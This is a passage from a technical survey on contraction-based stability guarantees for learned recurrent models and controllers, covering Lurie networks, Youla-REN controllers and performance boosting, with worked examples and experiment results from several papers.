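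−log ρ ≤ C τ^(1/(2p−1)) log(e/τ)

for some constant C, once τ is small enough. With p = 1.5, reducing the error a hundredfold means bringing ρ about ten times closer to 1, apart from the logarithm.

In Song's experiments at a fixed ρ, the largest linear state-space model left 1.1% of the variance unexplained for a power-law target. It left 0.0007% for an exponential target that decayed at rate ρ, but 4.5% for a slower exponential, and adding states did not help. The model therefore struggled because the target's memory decayed more slowly than the contraction rate allowed, not because it followed a power law. Raising ρ towards 1 steadily improved this model, while a gated recurrent network stopped improving.

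### Where forgetting helps, and where it loses something

Forgetting suits many physical systems. Friction, electrical resistance and viscosity dissipate the effects of old inputs, and a model of a damped structure that never settles is wrong. It is also what an observer needs to recover from a wrong starting estimate. Andrieu and colleagues give the example of a network whose cells obey

dz/dt = κ(−az + λ tanh(z + Uo)),

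where o is the measurement. The cell meets their contraction condition if a − |λ| ≥ 1. With a = 1 and λ = 2, by contrast, it has two stable rest points at o = 0, near z = 1.92 and z = −1.92, and a wrong initial guess could decide where it ends up.

In the Youla parameterization, the learned part of the controller turns an observer's prediction errors into an extra control signal. Wang and colleagues prove that for a linear plant, every controller that makes the whole loop contracting and Lipschitz can be built with a learned part that is contracting and Lipschitz. The complete controller need not be contracting. For example, the plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ with the integrating controller ζₜ₊₁ = ζₜ + xₜ, uₜ = −0.1ζₜ forms a contracting loop, although the controller alone keeps any difference between two initial states when given the same input. Requiring the learned part to be contracting and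 Lipschitz still excludes loops meant to oscillate or to settle at different points under the same input.

Biological models often need to represent this kind of behavior. Epidemic models typically have one rest point without the disease and another at which it persists, so they are not contracting in any norm, as *Compound matrices in systems and control theory* (2022) notes. In *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025) list circuits in the nervous system with several stable states or sustained oscillations. In some theories of associative memory, each stored pattern is a rest point, and recall means moving to the nearest one. In robotics, Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their contracting model has only one rest point, so a user with several goals has to change it by hand.

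Sequence models face the problem in state tracking, which *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) defines as maintaining an automaton's running state while reading a sequence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a linear recurrent network that counts repetitions of "ab" with a matrix A satisfying A⁶ = I. After six repetitions, the gap between any two states returns to its original size, so the network is not contracting. For the same reason, a network that tracks odd and even by flipping a state's sign needs an eigenvalue of −1 to keep the state from shrinking. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes negative eigenvalues as important for state tracking in DeltaNet, a recent linear recurrent architecture.

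*The Automaton Underneath* tests networks built from reflections, which preserve the lengths of vectors. Networks without an additive input term learned automata exactly and remained correct on sequences of 512 symbols, 16 times the training length, while those with the term fitted sequences of the training length but failed on longer ones. Preserving the state is therefore not enough for state tracking, but a contracting model with a continuous output cannot track state over sequences of unlimited length.

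### k-contraction and Lurie networks

Contraction shrinks the length of every curve of initial states. The weaker property of k-contraction requires only that k-dimensional volumes shrink exponentially, so 2-contraction shrinks areas and 3-contraction shrinks ordinary volumes. A 2-contracting system can have two rest points, because the line between them has no area, but it cannot have a periodic orbit. The dynamics would carry the orbit onto itself while shrinking any surface bounded by it, so the surface with the smallest possible area would become a smaller one with the same edge, which is a contradiction.

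In a time-invariant 2-contracting system, every bounded trajectory converges to a rest point, though different trajectories may converge to different ones. A 3-contracting system can also have limit cycles.

Richardson and colleagues build this property into a Lurie network, a linear system in feedback with activations:

dx/dt = Ax + BΦ(Cx + b_y) + b_x.

The slopes of the activations Φ lie between 0 and g. Let m_k be the average of the k largest eigenvalues of ½(A + Aᵀ), and let σᵢ denote the i-th largest singular value. The network is k-contracting if m_k < 0 and

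g² Σ σᵢ(B)² σᵢ(C)² < k·m_k², with the sum running from i = 1 to k.

This extends a condition from *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (Ofir, Ovseevich and Margaliot, 2022). For k = 1, that condition reduces to a standard small-gain test.

Take the bistable cell from above and add a second state:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), dy/dt = −5y + tanh(x + 1).

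Here g = 1 and the sum is 8 for both k = 1 and k = 2. For k = 1 the right side is 1, so the test fails, as it must for a system with several rest points. For k = 2 the average m₂ is −3 and the right side is 18, so the network is 2-contracting. Its rest points are near (−1.92, −0.14), (0, 0.15) and (1.92, 0.20). Richardson and colleagues write that the rest points of a 2-contracting model must lie on a line, but these three do not lie on a straight line.

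Training such a network involves choosing B and C freely, then making the eigenvalues of ½(A + Aᵀ) low enough to satisfy the inequality. One version lowers all the eigenvalues below a common limit. A more flexible version leaves the k − 1 largest free and lowers the others to compensate, so A may be unstable by itself. In that case the certificate does not rule out divergence. For example, with A = diag(0.5, −1) and B = 0, areas shrink but the first state grows without limit.

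The experiments used three simulated systems with three states each: a model of converging opinions, a Hopfield network (an associative memory) with two stable rest points, and a simple attractor meant to resemble working memory. Each cell below gives the mean squared error on ordinary test data, averaged over three training runs, followed by the best run's error on longer trajectories that start outside the training range.

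| Model | Opinions | Hopfield network | Simple attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-contracting Lurie network | 0.00008 / 0.0029 | 0.015 / 0.056 | 0.0035 / 0.23 |
| Unconstrained Lurie network | 0.0037 / 0.064 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 5.96 |
| Neural ODE | 0.0002 / 0.012 | 0.025 / 1.09 | 0.020 / 2.31 |
| Contracting recurrent network | 0.00086 / 0.010 | 0.29 / 2.38 | 3.12 / 20.9 |

The contracting network did well only on the opinion model, the one system with a single rest point. Using k = 3 for all three systems gave results similar to using k = 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so users need not know the correct value in advance.

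On ten coupled Hopfield networks with 30 states in total, the k-contracting network had an error of 0.238, compared with 0.138 for the neural ODE. A version divided into coupled modules reached 0.016, but it had an advantage because it uses the same coupling formula that was used to generate the data.

The theory also covers only networks without external inputs, so the data enter through the initial state. When inputs vary over time, k-contraction does not guarantee stability, and Richardson and colleagues leave finding suitable conditions on the inputs to future work. A k-contracting Lurie network therefore cannot simply replace a REN in a controller.

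### Slow expansion and local contraction

A REN can keep its inputs and gain some of the excluded behavior if the designer sets the contraction rate slightly above one, an option Revay and colleagues mention for "slowly expanding" networks. The same formulas then limit how fast gaps between trajectories may grow instead of making them shrink. The network can then represent an exact integrator, as well as slow switches and oscillators. With a rate of 1.001, gaps can grow about 2.7-fold in 1,000 steps, not counting the overshoot, which may be acceptable for a task of that length. With a rate of 1.01, the factor is about 21,000, and the limit is too loose to be useful.

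Another option is to require contraction only in part of the state space. Aylward and colleagues restate a theorem by Lohmiller and Slotine for this case. If a ball of constant radius around a chosen trajectory, measured in the contraction metric, always stays inside the contracting region, every trajectory that starts in the ball remains there and converges to the chosen one.

For the cell dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), the slope of the right-hand side is negative wherever |x| exceeds about 0.88. The theorem therefore guarantees that trajectories starting between 0.9 and 2.9 converge to the rest point at 1.92, and that those starting between −2.9 and −0.9 converge to −1.92. The cell can store one bit in the sign of x. The guarantee is conservative, since every positive starting point leads to 1.92. It also does not cover disturbances that push the state across zero and erase the bit, so the designer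 has to bound those separately.

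## 2021–2026: Learning controllers with the Youla parameterization

RENs and R2DNs are stable for every parameter value, but a stable controller and a stable plant can form an unstable loop. For example, the state of the plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ decays to zero without input, but the memoryless controller uₜ = kxₜ changes the dynamics to xₜ₊₁ = (0.5 + k)xₜ. With k = 0.6, the state grows by 10% per step.

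The small-gain condition rules out this controller, but it also rules out good ones. The plant has a Lipschitz bound of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so only controllers with a bound below 0.5 meet the condition. The loop is stable for every k between −1.5 and 0.5, so the condition excludes half of the stable range, including k = −0.5, which brings the state to zero in one step. If the plant is unstable, its gain is infinite and no controller meets the condition.

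The Youla parameterization, which Youla and Kučera developed separately in the 1970s, avoids this problem by giving the learned part of the controller innovations instead of measurements. Innovations are the differences between the measurements and an observer's predictions.

### Why the added signal does not come back

Suppose the plant is linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v.

The plus sign marks the next time step, w is now an unknown disturbance, and v is measurement noise. The designer begins with a base controller that already stabilizes the plant. It consists of an observer and a feedback gain K:

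x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + Lỹ, ỹ = y − Cx̂, u = −Kx̂ + ũ.

If the plant can be stabilized from its measurements, standard methods give matrices K and L that make A − BK and A − LC stable. The base controller alone has ũ = 0, and the learned part sets ũ = Q(ỹ), where the Youla parameter Q can be any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound.

Let e = x − x̂ be the observer's error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

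e⁺ = (A − LC)e + w − Lv, ỹ = Ce + v.

The control signal has cancelled, because the plant and the observer both receive it. The innovations therefore depend only on the disturbances, the noise and the initial error, and nothing that Q does can change them. The plant's state obeys

x⁺ = (A − BK)x + BKe + Bũ + w.

Signals now pass through a chain of stable systems: from the disturbances to the innovations, through Q, and on to the plant. If two runs have the same disturbances, their innovations converge, then the outputs of Q, then the plant states. With d for the disturbances and noise together, and z for the plant's state and control signal, Wang and colleagues write the whole response as

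z = T₀d + T₁Q(T₂d),

where T₀, T₁ and T₂ are stable linear systems that do not depend on Q. This formula is also why the echo state controllers of 2021 led to a convex problem.

The Youla parameterization guarantees stability, but good performance has to come from training. For the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w with y = x, the base controller can be zero and the observer can be x̂⁺ = 0.5x̂ + u. Choosing Q(ỹ) = kỹ, where ỹ = y − x̂ equals the observer error e, gives e⁺ = 0.5e + w and x⁺ = 0.5x + ke + w. This system is stable even for k = 1,000, but the controller is useless because a single disturbance of size 1 drives the state to about 1,000 before it returns.

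### From free numbers to stabilizing controllers

As noted in the previous section, for a linear plant this form covers every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. The proof builds Q from such a controller and a copy of the observer. The controller receives the reconstructed measurement Cx̂ + ỹ, and Q outputs the difference between the controller's command and −Kx̂. Inside Q, the controller runs in a loop with a simulated plant that has disturbance Lỹ and measurement noise ỹ. The original loop is contracting and Lipschitz for all disturbances, so Q is too.

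For example, take the integrating controller from the previous section, ζ⁺ = ζ + x with u = −0.1ζ. For a given input x, the effect of its initial state never decays, but the corresponding Q has the state matrix [0.5 −0.1; 1 1], whose eigenvalues have magnitude 0.77.

Using a REN for Q gives a controller that Wang and colleagues call a Youla-REN. Unconstrained parameters determine the REN's weights, and the REN is contracting and Lipschitz for any values of those parameters. The Youla structure then turns it into a stabilizing controller. Ordinary gradient descent can train the parameters, as can random search, which perturbs them, measures how well each perturbed controller performs and estimates a gradient from the differences. Every controller tried during training keeps the modelled loop stable, which matters if the trials take place on real hardware.

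They tested both training methods on a simulated linear model of a cart balancing a pole, with ten random seeds each. The Youla-REN reached the lowest cost in the fewest epochs. A Youla controller with an LSTM as Q had a similar final cost but learned more slowly and had no stability guarantee. Every type of network tested performed better with the innovations as input than with the measurements.

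### What a nonlinear Q can do

For a linear plant with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best controller is linear, but this no longer holds when the control signal is limited. In the 2021 echo state example, the control signal was limited to 5 units, while disturbances entering the plant at the same point reached 10. A linear Q responds in proportion to the disturbance. To stay within the limit when a lasting disturbance reaches 10 units, it can cancel only half of it, and so it cancels only half of a small one too. The nonlinear Q removed small disturbances completely while staying within the limit.

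*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) trained a linear and a nonlinear Q to control a cart and pole of unknown mass, with a penalty on control signals that exceeded the limit of 5. Both controllers used large signals when the state was far from its target. The nonlinear one returned to within the limit after a few steps, while the linear one continued to exceed it. The nonlinear Q had an 11.5% lower cost.

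### Projecting onto the stabilizing controllers

A controller can also be a REN that reads the measurements directly, if training keeps its weights inside a set that guarantees a stable loop. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, took this route, which needs no base controller. They stack the states of the plant and the controller into one vector ξ and rescale the activations so that each neuron's output rᵢ is never larger in magnitude than its input pᵢ. The loop is stable if some P ≻ 0 and some positive diagonal Λ satisfy

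ξ₊ᵀPξ₊ − ρ²ξᵀPξ + pᵀΛp − rᵀΛr < 0

for all ξ and r that are not both zero. On any real trajectory pᵀΛp is at least as large as rᵀΛr, so ξᵀPξ shrinks by at least the factor ρ² per step.

Here P and Λ multiply the unknown controller weights. A change of variables from linear robust control turns the condition into an LMI. For a linear plant, the LMI still covers every controller that satisfies the original condition. After each gradient step, an SDP solver moves the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. The method also handles plants with nonlinear parts whose graphs lie between two lines through the origin. For these plants, the problem is not convex in all unknowns together, so the solver alternates between solving for the controller and solving for the multipliers of the plant's nonlinearity.

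In one experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues replaced the equations of a pendulum with a neural network fitted to data, and projected their controller onto the set of controllers that stabilize this learned model. The controller also brought the true pendulum to rest from all 49 starting points tested, although the stability guarantee covered only the learned model.

The guarantee applies to one rest point, the origin, and does not cover how arbitrary trajectories behave relative to one another. Projection is also slow. Wang and colleagues timed an earlier projection method, from *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021), which uses ordinary recurrent networks. Its time per epoch rose from 0.64 to 36.76 seconds as the network grew from 20 to 140 neurons, compared with 0.03 to 0.18 seconds for the Youla-REN. Projection is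 still used where designers want other guarantees. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), for example, applies it to a dissipativity condition for the whole loop.

### Nonlinear plants

The cancellation that makes Q harmless depends on linearity. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues work out what survives for a nonlinear plant

x⁺ = f(x, η, u) + w, y = h(x) + v,

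where η stands for inputs that the controller knows, such as a reference signal. They assume that the base controller makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, and that the observer is contracting, Lipschitz and correct, so that without disturbances it follows the true state once it has found it. The plant itself may be unstable.

If the sensors measure the whole state without noise, the linear result carries over. The observer only has to predict the next state from the current one, and the innovation is

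ỹₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, ηₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) = wₜ₋₁,

the disturbance of the previous step. As in the linear case, the control signal cannot influence it.

If the sensors measure only part of the state, a weaker result holds. A Q with a finite ℓ2 gain gives the loop a finite ℓ2 gain, and the base controller only has to provide a finite ℓ2 gain too. This keeps signals bounded but does not make trajectories converge. Contraction is difficult to achieve when the plant is nonlinear and the measurements are incomplete.

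| Plant | Measurements | Desired property | Does every suitable Q provide it? | Does the form cover every controller that provides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | partial | contracting and Lipschitz | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear | full state, no noise | contracting and Lipschitz | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear | partial | finite ℓ2 gain | yes | yes, if the base controller has a finite gain |
| Nonlinear | partial | contracting and Lipschitz | no | yes, for observers of a common form |

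### A loop that loses contraction

Barbara and colleagues demonstrate the failure with one state. Without the reference signal, their plant and observer are

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w, x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + u,

with y = x and no base controller, since the plant is already contracting. The Youla parameter has no memory and a Lipschitz bound of 5:

u = Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0).

With w = 2 at every step, a run that starts from x = 0 and x̂ = −1 has an initial innovation of 1, so u = −2.5 and the next values are x = −0.5 and x̂ = −2. The state then moves to −2.75, −0.375 and −2.19, and eventually settles at about −1.44. If the run starts from x = −1 and x̂ = 0 instead, the state moves to 2.5, −6.75, −8.38 and 6.19, and eventually cycles through 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. The two runs never converge to each other, even though they have the same disturbance and every part of the loop is contracting.

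The error equation explains why:

e⁺ = 0.5|x̂ + e| − 0.5|x̂| + w.

Unlike in the linear case, x̂ does not cancel. The control signal changes x̂, which changes the error, the innovations and then the next control signal, so Q is part of a feedback loop. When w = 0 and the initial estimate is correct, the error stays at zero and the loop has no effect.

The example measures the full state, y = x, but contraction fails because the observer ignores the measurement. Using it to compute 0.5|y| + u would make the innovation equal to the last disturbance and restore contraction.

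### Contraction up to a tube

The error in this example still stays bounded, because the plant and the observer are copies of the same contracting system and their inputs differ only by w. For any u, |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + |w|, so with w = 2, |e| eventually stays below any number above 4. In the three-step cycle, |e| peaks at about 2.86.

In general, if the observer contracts at rate α with overshoot β and Lipschitz bound γ, Barbara and colleagues show that

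|eₜ| ≤ βαᵗ|e₀| + (β√(γ² + 1) / (1 − α)) · (largest |d| so far).

Q does not appear in this bound. A bounded error means bounded innovations, which then pass through systems that are contracting and Lipschitz. The difference Δχ between any two trajectories of the whole loop with the same inputs and disturbances therefore satisfies

|Δχₜ| ≤ καᵗ + γ₁ · (largest |d| so far),

with a new rate α < 1 and a number κ that depends on the initial states. They call this d-tube contraction. The disturbed trajectory ends up inside a tube around the undisturbed one, and the width of the tube is proportional to the disturbance. The constant γ₁ grows with the Lipschitz bound of Q, so an aggressive Q can make the tube wide.

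The property is stronger than a finite gain because the loop still responds smoothly to the known inputs η. Barbara and colleagues therefore advise estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the estimates to the controller as known inputs, so that less of the disturbance remains in d.

Without disturbances, the tube vanishes and all trajectories converge exponentially, even if the observer starts from a wrong estimate. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) had already proved this case in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, under the name "contraction with transients". The name refers to an overshoot that depends on the initial observer errors as well as the distance between the two starting states.

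### Limiting the gain of Q

A small enough Lipschitz bound on Q restores full contraction. In the example, the plant and the observer each have a Lipschitz bound of 2, so a change in the added signal can change the innovations by at most 4 times as much. By the small-gain condition, any contracting Q with a bound below 1/4 keeps the loop contracting. The Q in the counterexample exceeds this limit by a factor of 20.

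The same remedy works for a wrong plant model, which breaks the cancellation even in a linear loop. If the observer assumes x⁺ = 0.5x + u but the true coefficient is 0.6, the error obeys e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.1x, apart from disturbances, so the state affects the innovations. With Q(ỹ) = kỹ, the loop is stable only for k between −7 and 2. The gain from the added signal to the innovations is 0.1/(0.4 · 0.5) = 0.5, so the small-gain condition allows |k| < 2. If the learned part read the measurement instead, the relevant gain would be 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the condition would allow only |k| < 0.4. Innovations contain only the part of the response that the model failed to predict, so a good model allows Q a larger gain.

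Wang and Manchester used this in 2021 for a cart and pole whose pole could weigh anywhere from 0.2 to 2 kg. The condition permitted a Lipschitz bound of 60 for Q with innovations as input, compared with about 6 for a network with the state as input. After 250 epochs, the Youla-REN's cost was 0.55% above that of optimal linear controllers designed with the mass known. With unconstrained networks in place of Q, the final cost was 7.72% above the optimum for an LSTM and 9.31% above it for a tanh network. For starting positions outside the training range, these gaps grew to 16.14% and 12.55%, while the Youla-REN stayed close to the optimum.

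One number for all frequencies can still be needlessly strict, since model errors usually matter more at some frequencies than at others. In *React to Surprises*, Q therefore consists of a learned system Q̄ between two fixed stable filters. The loop is guaranteed to be contracting and Lipschitz if γμ < 1, where γ is the Lipschitz bound of Q̄ and μ is that of the rest of the loop with the filters attached. Well-chosen filters let Q respond strongly at frequencies where the rest of the loop responds weakly. General incremental IQCs can replace the two Lipschitz bounds.

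### Which controllers the nonlinear form covers

For a partially observed nonlinear plant, the converse uses the same construction as in the linear case, with the controller running inside Q in a loop with the observer. This Q is contracting and Lipschitz if the controller stabilizes the observer as well as the plant. Barbara and colleagues show that it does so automatically if the observer is a copy of the plant plus a correction,

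x̂⁺ = f(x̂, η, u) + L(η, y − h(x̂)),

because the innovations then act on the copy exactly as disturbances and noise act on the plant. In that case, the Youla form contains every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz for all disturbances. It also contains some that achieve only d-tube contraction, such as the one in the counterexample. An observer learned as a free REN generally lacks this structure, and for such an observer one has to check the condition separately.

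### Rewards that ignore stability

A Youla-REN can preserve stability even when the reward does not include it. Barbara and colleagues simulated a nonlinear plant with three states, two of them measured, and penalized only the size of the control signal, with a 500-fold penalty above a soft limit. Applying no control minimizes the total penalty, but the state then diverges from some starting points. The trained Youla-REN preserved stability, kept the signal within the limit most of the time and reduced the total penalty well below the base controller's.

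They state that this plant meets their assumptions, but the Lipschitz condition can hold only in a bounded region. With the paper's base controller, k = 1.5, adding a constant signal c brings the third state to c/1.5 and the second to c/1.5 − (c/1.5)². The second state's slope with respect to c grows without limit, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all c.

Wang and Manchester found something similar in 2021 for the cart and pole with the cost u². Their controller used very little force and stayed stable, but the cart could drift slowly to a rest position other than the target. The guarantee ensures only that the loop settles, so the reward must specify the rest position.

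### Short training runs

A slowly growing instability may not show up before a training simulation ends. Barbara and colleagues tested for this problem on a classic linear example, published by Doyle in 1978, in which the optimal controller is very close to unstable ones. They trained on 100-second simulations and compared the Youla-REN with a residual controller, which adds the same kind of network to the same base controller but feeds it the measurements instead of the innovations.

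Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The residual controllers never came close to that cost, and their costs fluctuated widely. At epoch 687, one was clearly unstable. At epochs 1,500 and 4,000, the residual controllers beat the base controller over the 100 simulated seconds used in training, but became unstable when the simulation ran longer.

However, the Youla-REN's guarantee assumes an exact model. Doyle devised the example to show how fragile an optimal controller can be. With the weights used here, raising the actuator's strength by about 0.003% destabilizes the optimal continuous-time controller. A learned controller that performs almost as well is probably fragile too.

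### Uncertain plants

The third experiment in *React to Surprises* includes model error. The plant is again a linear cart and pole, with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, while the base controller and its observer are designed for 0.2 kg. The team set the Lipschitz bound of Q̄ from the small-gain condition and used a filter that suppresses slow signals. The table compares three designs, all with a stability guarantee. The third column gives the bound of Q̄ multiplied by the filter's largest gain.

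| Learned part reads | Bound of Q̄ | Largest permitted gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations, with filter | 1.7 | 3,400 | close to optimal |
| Innovations, without filter | 120 | 120 | higher cost |
| Measurements, with filter | 0.15 | 15 | far higher cost |

The filter allows large gains only for fast signals. For constant signals, the first design permits a gain of 0.04. The third design's filter has the same shape, so its permitted gain is about 1/230 of the first design's at every frequency. Replacing the nonlinear Q̄ with a linear one also raised the cost considerably. Barbara and colleagues infer from this that the nonlinear controller may learn to adapt to the mass.

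Across all masses, the filtered Youla-REN performed nearly as well as time-invariant optimal controllers that were given the mass. A residual LSTM without a stability guarantee also did well for most masses. With a light pole, however, it performed close to the Youla-REN within the training horizon but quickly diverged beyond it. LSTMs without a base controller sometimes performed about as well as the Youla-REN after many more training epochs, but they were also unstable in long runs.

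### Strongly nonlinear machines

The last two experiments used linear plants. In 2023, Barbara and colleagues had used two harder plants, a steel ball suspended below an electromagnet and a pendulum on a motor-driven rotating arm. Sensors measured only part of each plant's state. On the magnetic task, the Youla-REN outperformed an LSTM that read the measurements, but the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum. The best learned controllers matched model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes upcoming control signals while the system runs.

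The team also tested attacks that added small, deliberately chosen errors to the measurements. Lowering the Lipschitz bound of Q generally made the loop more robust to these attacks but worsened performance without them. On the pendulum, however, the smallest bound tested, 25, produced less robust controllers than somewhat larger bounds did.

The 2023 theorem does not fully cover these simulations, since both included random noise and the theorem assumes no unknown disturbances. The pendulum's base controller also violates the theorem's assumptions. No continuous feedback law can swing a pendulum upright from every position, and this controller switched between a swing-up rule and a balancing rule, which the smoothness conditions exclude.

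*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the same structure to fast flight, with a contracting Q around an existing flight controller. But for many robots, engineers have only a controller designed from a linear approximation, which works near one operating point. For this case, *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) represents every controller that locally stabilizes a rest point as a linear feedback plus learnable Youla dynamics. The stability guarantee is no longer global, but engineers can usually find the base controller this method needs.

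## 2024–2026: Performance boosting for systems that are already stable

Many machines already have a controller that brings them to their target, but they may move slowly, waste energy or collide with something on the way. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, use "performance boosting" to mean improving such a system without losing its stability. They assume that the plant is stable, by itself or with a base controller, and that sensors measure its whole state. Their controller resembles the Youla controllers of the previous section but guarantees a weaker kind of stability, which lets them assume less about the plant.

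### Reconstructing the disturbance

Write the plant as

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) + wₜ,

where f includes any base controller, u is the signal that the learned part adds, and w is an unknown disturbance. The initial state counts as the first disturbance, w₀ = x₀. The controller contains a copy of f and computes

ŵₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁), uₜ = Q(ŵ₀, …, ŵₜ).

This structure is internal model control, which chemical engineers were already using in the early 1980s. The learned operator Q has the same role as the Youla parameter.

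Stability here means ℓp-stability, which requires every input in ℓp to produce an output in ℓp. For finite p, a signal belongs to ℓp if the sum of |xₜ|ᵖ over all time is finite. With p = 2, the signal has finite energy and therefore fades to zero, while p = ∞ only requires it to stay bounded.

If the copy of f is exact, ŵ equals w, so there is no feedback loop around Q, as with the full-state innovations in the previous section. An ℓp-stable Q maps a disturbance w in ℓp to a control signal Q(w) in ℓp, and the stable plant responds to both with a state in ℓp, so every such Q keeps the system stable.

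Conversely, any controller that preserves stability can be written using some ℓp-stable Q. In its closed loop, each disturbance sequence w produces one control sequence u, and this map from w to u is ℓp-stable, so it can serve as Q. The loop built with this Q behaves identically to the original because both start from the same state and, at every later step, combine the same past states and control signals with the same disturbance.

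For the previous section's example plant, xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁ + wₜ, the controller uₜ = kxₜ corresponds to

Q(w)ₜ = k · (wₜ + (0.5 + k)wₜ₋₁ + (0.5 + k)²wₜ₋₂ + …).

With k = −0.5, Q multiplies the latest disturbance by −0.5. Setting k = 0.6 destabilizes the loop, and Q is also unstable because its weights grow.

If the base controller is not stable, for example because it contains an integrator, every stable Q still gives a stabilizing controller, but the form may miss some stabilizing controllers. In a network of coupled machines, each machine can have its own Q that takes only the local ŵ as input. Reconstructing this signal requires the states of neighboring machines but no others.

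### Stability without contraction

ℓp-stability does not compare two runs of the system. Suppose Q outputs uₜ = 0.9ᵗ if x₀ is positive and −0.9ᵗ otherwise. Starting from 0.001 or −0.001, the example plant moves to about 1.5 or −1.5 before returning to zero. The loop is ℓ2-stable but has no Lipschitz bound. Such a jump can be useful to a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, which has to pass on one side or the other.

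Furieri and colleagues use a REN for Q. With no bias and a zero initial state, a Lipschitz-bounded REN maps zero to zero and is therefore ℓ2-stable for every parameter value. However, it can only approximate the jump with a steep transition, so the completeness result covers more controllers than training can reach. They also note that nobody knows whether RENs can approximate every ℓ2-stable operator.

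Contraction is more useful when a policy imitates demonstrations. Soleimani Abyaneh and colleagues (ICLR 2025) build imitation policies from contracting RENs, which helps a robot recover when it starts outside the region the demonstrations covered.

### When the copy is wrong

If the real plant differs from its copy by an error Δ(x, u), the controller reconstructs ŵ = w + Δ(x, u). The control signal now affects ŵ, so there is a loop again. Let γ_Δ and γ_Q be the gains of the error and of Q, and let γ_F be the gain of the real plant from control signal and disturbance to state. Then

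‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + γ_Δ(‖x‖ + ‖u‖), ‖x‖ ≤ γ_F(‖u‖ + ‖w‖), ‖u‖ ≤ γ_Q‖ŵ‖.

Substituting the last two inequalities into the first gives

(1 − γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)γ_Q)‖ŵ‖ ≤ (1 + γ_Δγ_F)‖w‖.

The reconstructed disturbance stays finite, and with it the whole loop, if

γ_Q < 1 / (γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)).

The table applies this condition to a controller that assumes a coefficient of 0.5 when the true one is larger. The last column gives the exact upper limit on k for the simple choice uₜ = kŵₜ.

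| True coefficient | Error gain γ_Δ | Plant gain γ_F | Permitted γ_Q | Exact limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 2.04 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The permitted gain falls quickly because a larger coefficient increases both the error and the plant's own gain. This limit on the gain disappears as the error shrinks to zero, unlike the small-gain limit on a controller that uses the state directly.

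The condition also requires the error to be zero when x and u are zero, so the model must have the correct equilibrium. Calculating γ_Δ for a real machine is difficult, so Furieri and colleagues suggest lowering the gain of Q until the loop is stable. The L2RU models that Zakwan and colleagues use in robot controllers suit this approach because the designer sets their ℓ2 gain in advance.

### Two robots and a narrow gap

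Furieri and colleagues simulated two round robots that were subject to nonlinear drag and had to pass through the same narrow gap between obstacles. A proportional base controller pulled each robot to its target but did not prevent collisions. The training loss penalized distance from the target, control energy, and coming too close to an obstacle or the other robot. Q was a REN with eight states, eight neurons and 864 parameters. They trained it on 100 random starting positions, with no disturbances after the start.

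The trained robots avoided collisions and reached their targets. When the team stopped training after 25%, 50% or 75% of the epochs, the robots took worse paths but still reached their targets. The robots also reached their targets when their true masses were 10% above or below the value in the controller's model. The team did not calculate the gains that appear in the mismatch condition, so this test does not show that the condition held. The error was also mild, because the target remains an equilibrium even when the mass is wrong.

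Two other controllers used the same base controller. One solved a small optimization problem at every step to find the smallest control signal that kept the robots apart over the next two steps. The other was a REN of almost the same size that took the state directly as input and had no stability constraint.

| Controller | Summed squared distance from target | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance boosting | 20.94 | none |
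| Step-by-step optimization | 25.81 | robots blocked each other after symmetric starts |
| Unconstrained REN | 26.60 | robots left their targets after the training horizon |

The step-by-step method minimizes control effort, not distance, which partly explains its higher score. The unconstrained REN failed the same way as the residual controllers in the previous section.

The designer can choose the cost function freely because stability does not depend on it. In one test with two robots, neither was supposed to overshoot its target vertically by more than 0.1. Adding a penalty for larger overshoots cut the share of time in violation from 67.49% to 5.43%. The penalty used the sum of the two robots' margins, so one robot's slack could offset the other's violation, which may explain some of the remaining violations.

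In another test, each robot had to visit three points in a prescribed order. The cost was written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "do not visit b until visiting a". The REN also had a trainable bias for each time step of the task, which lets the controller follow a learned schedule even when disturbances are small. Because the bias is zero after the task, its energy is finite.

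### Measuring only an output

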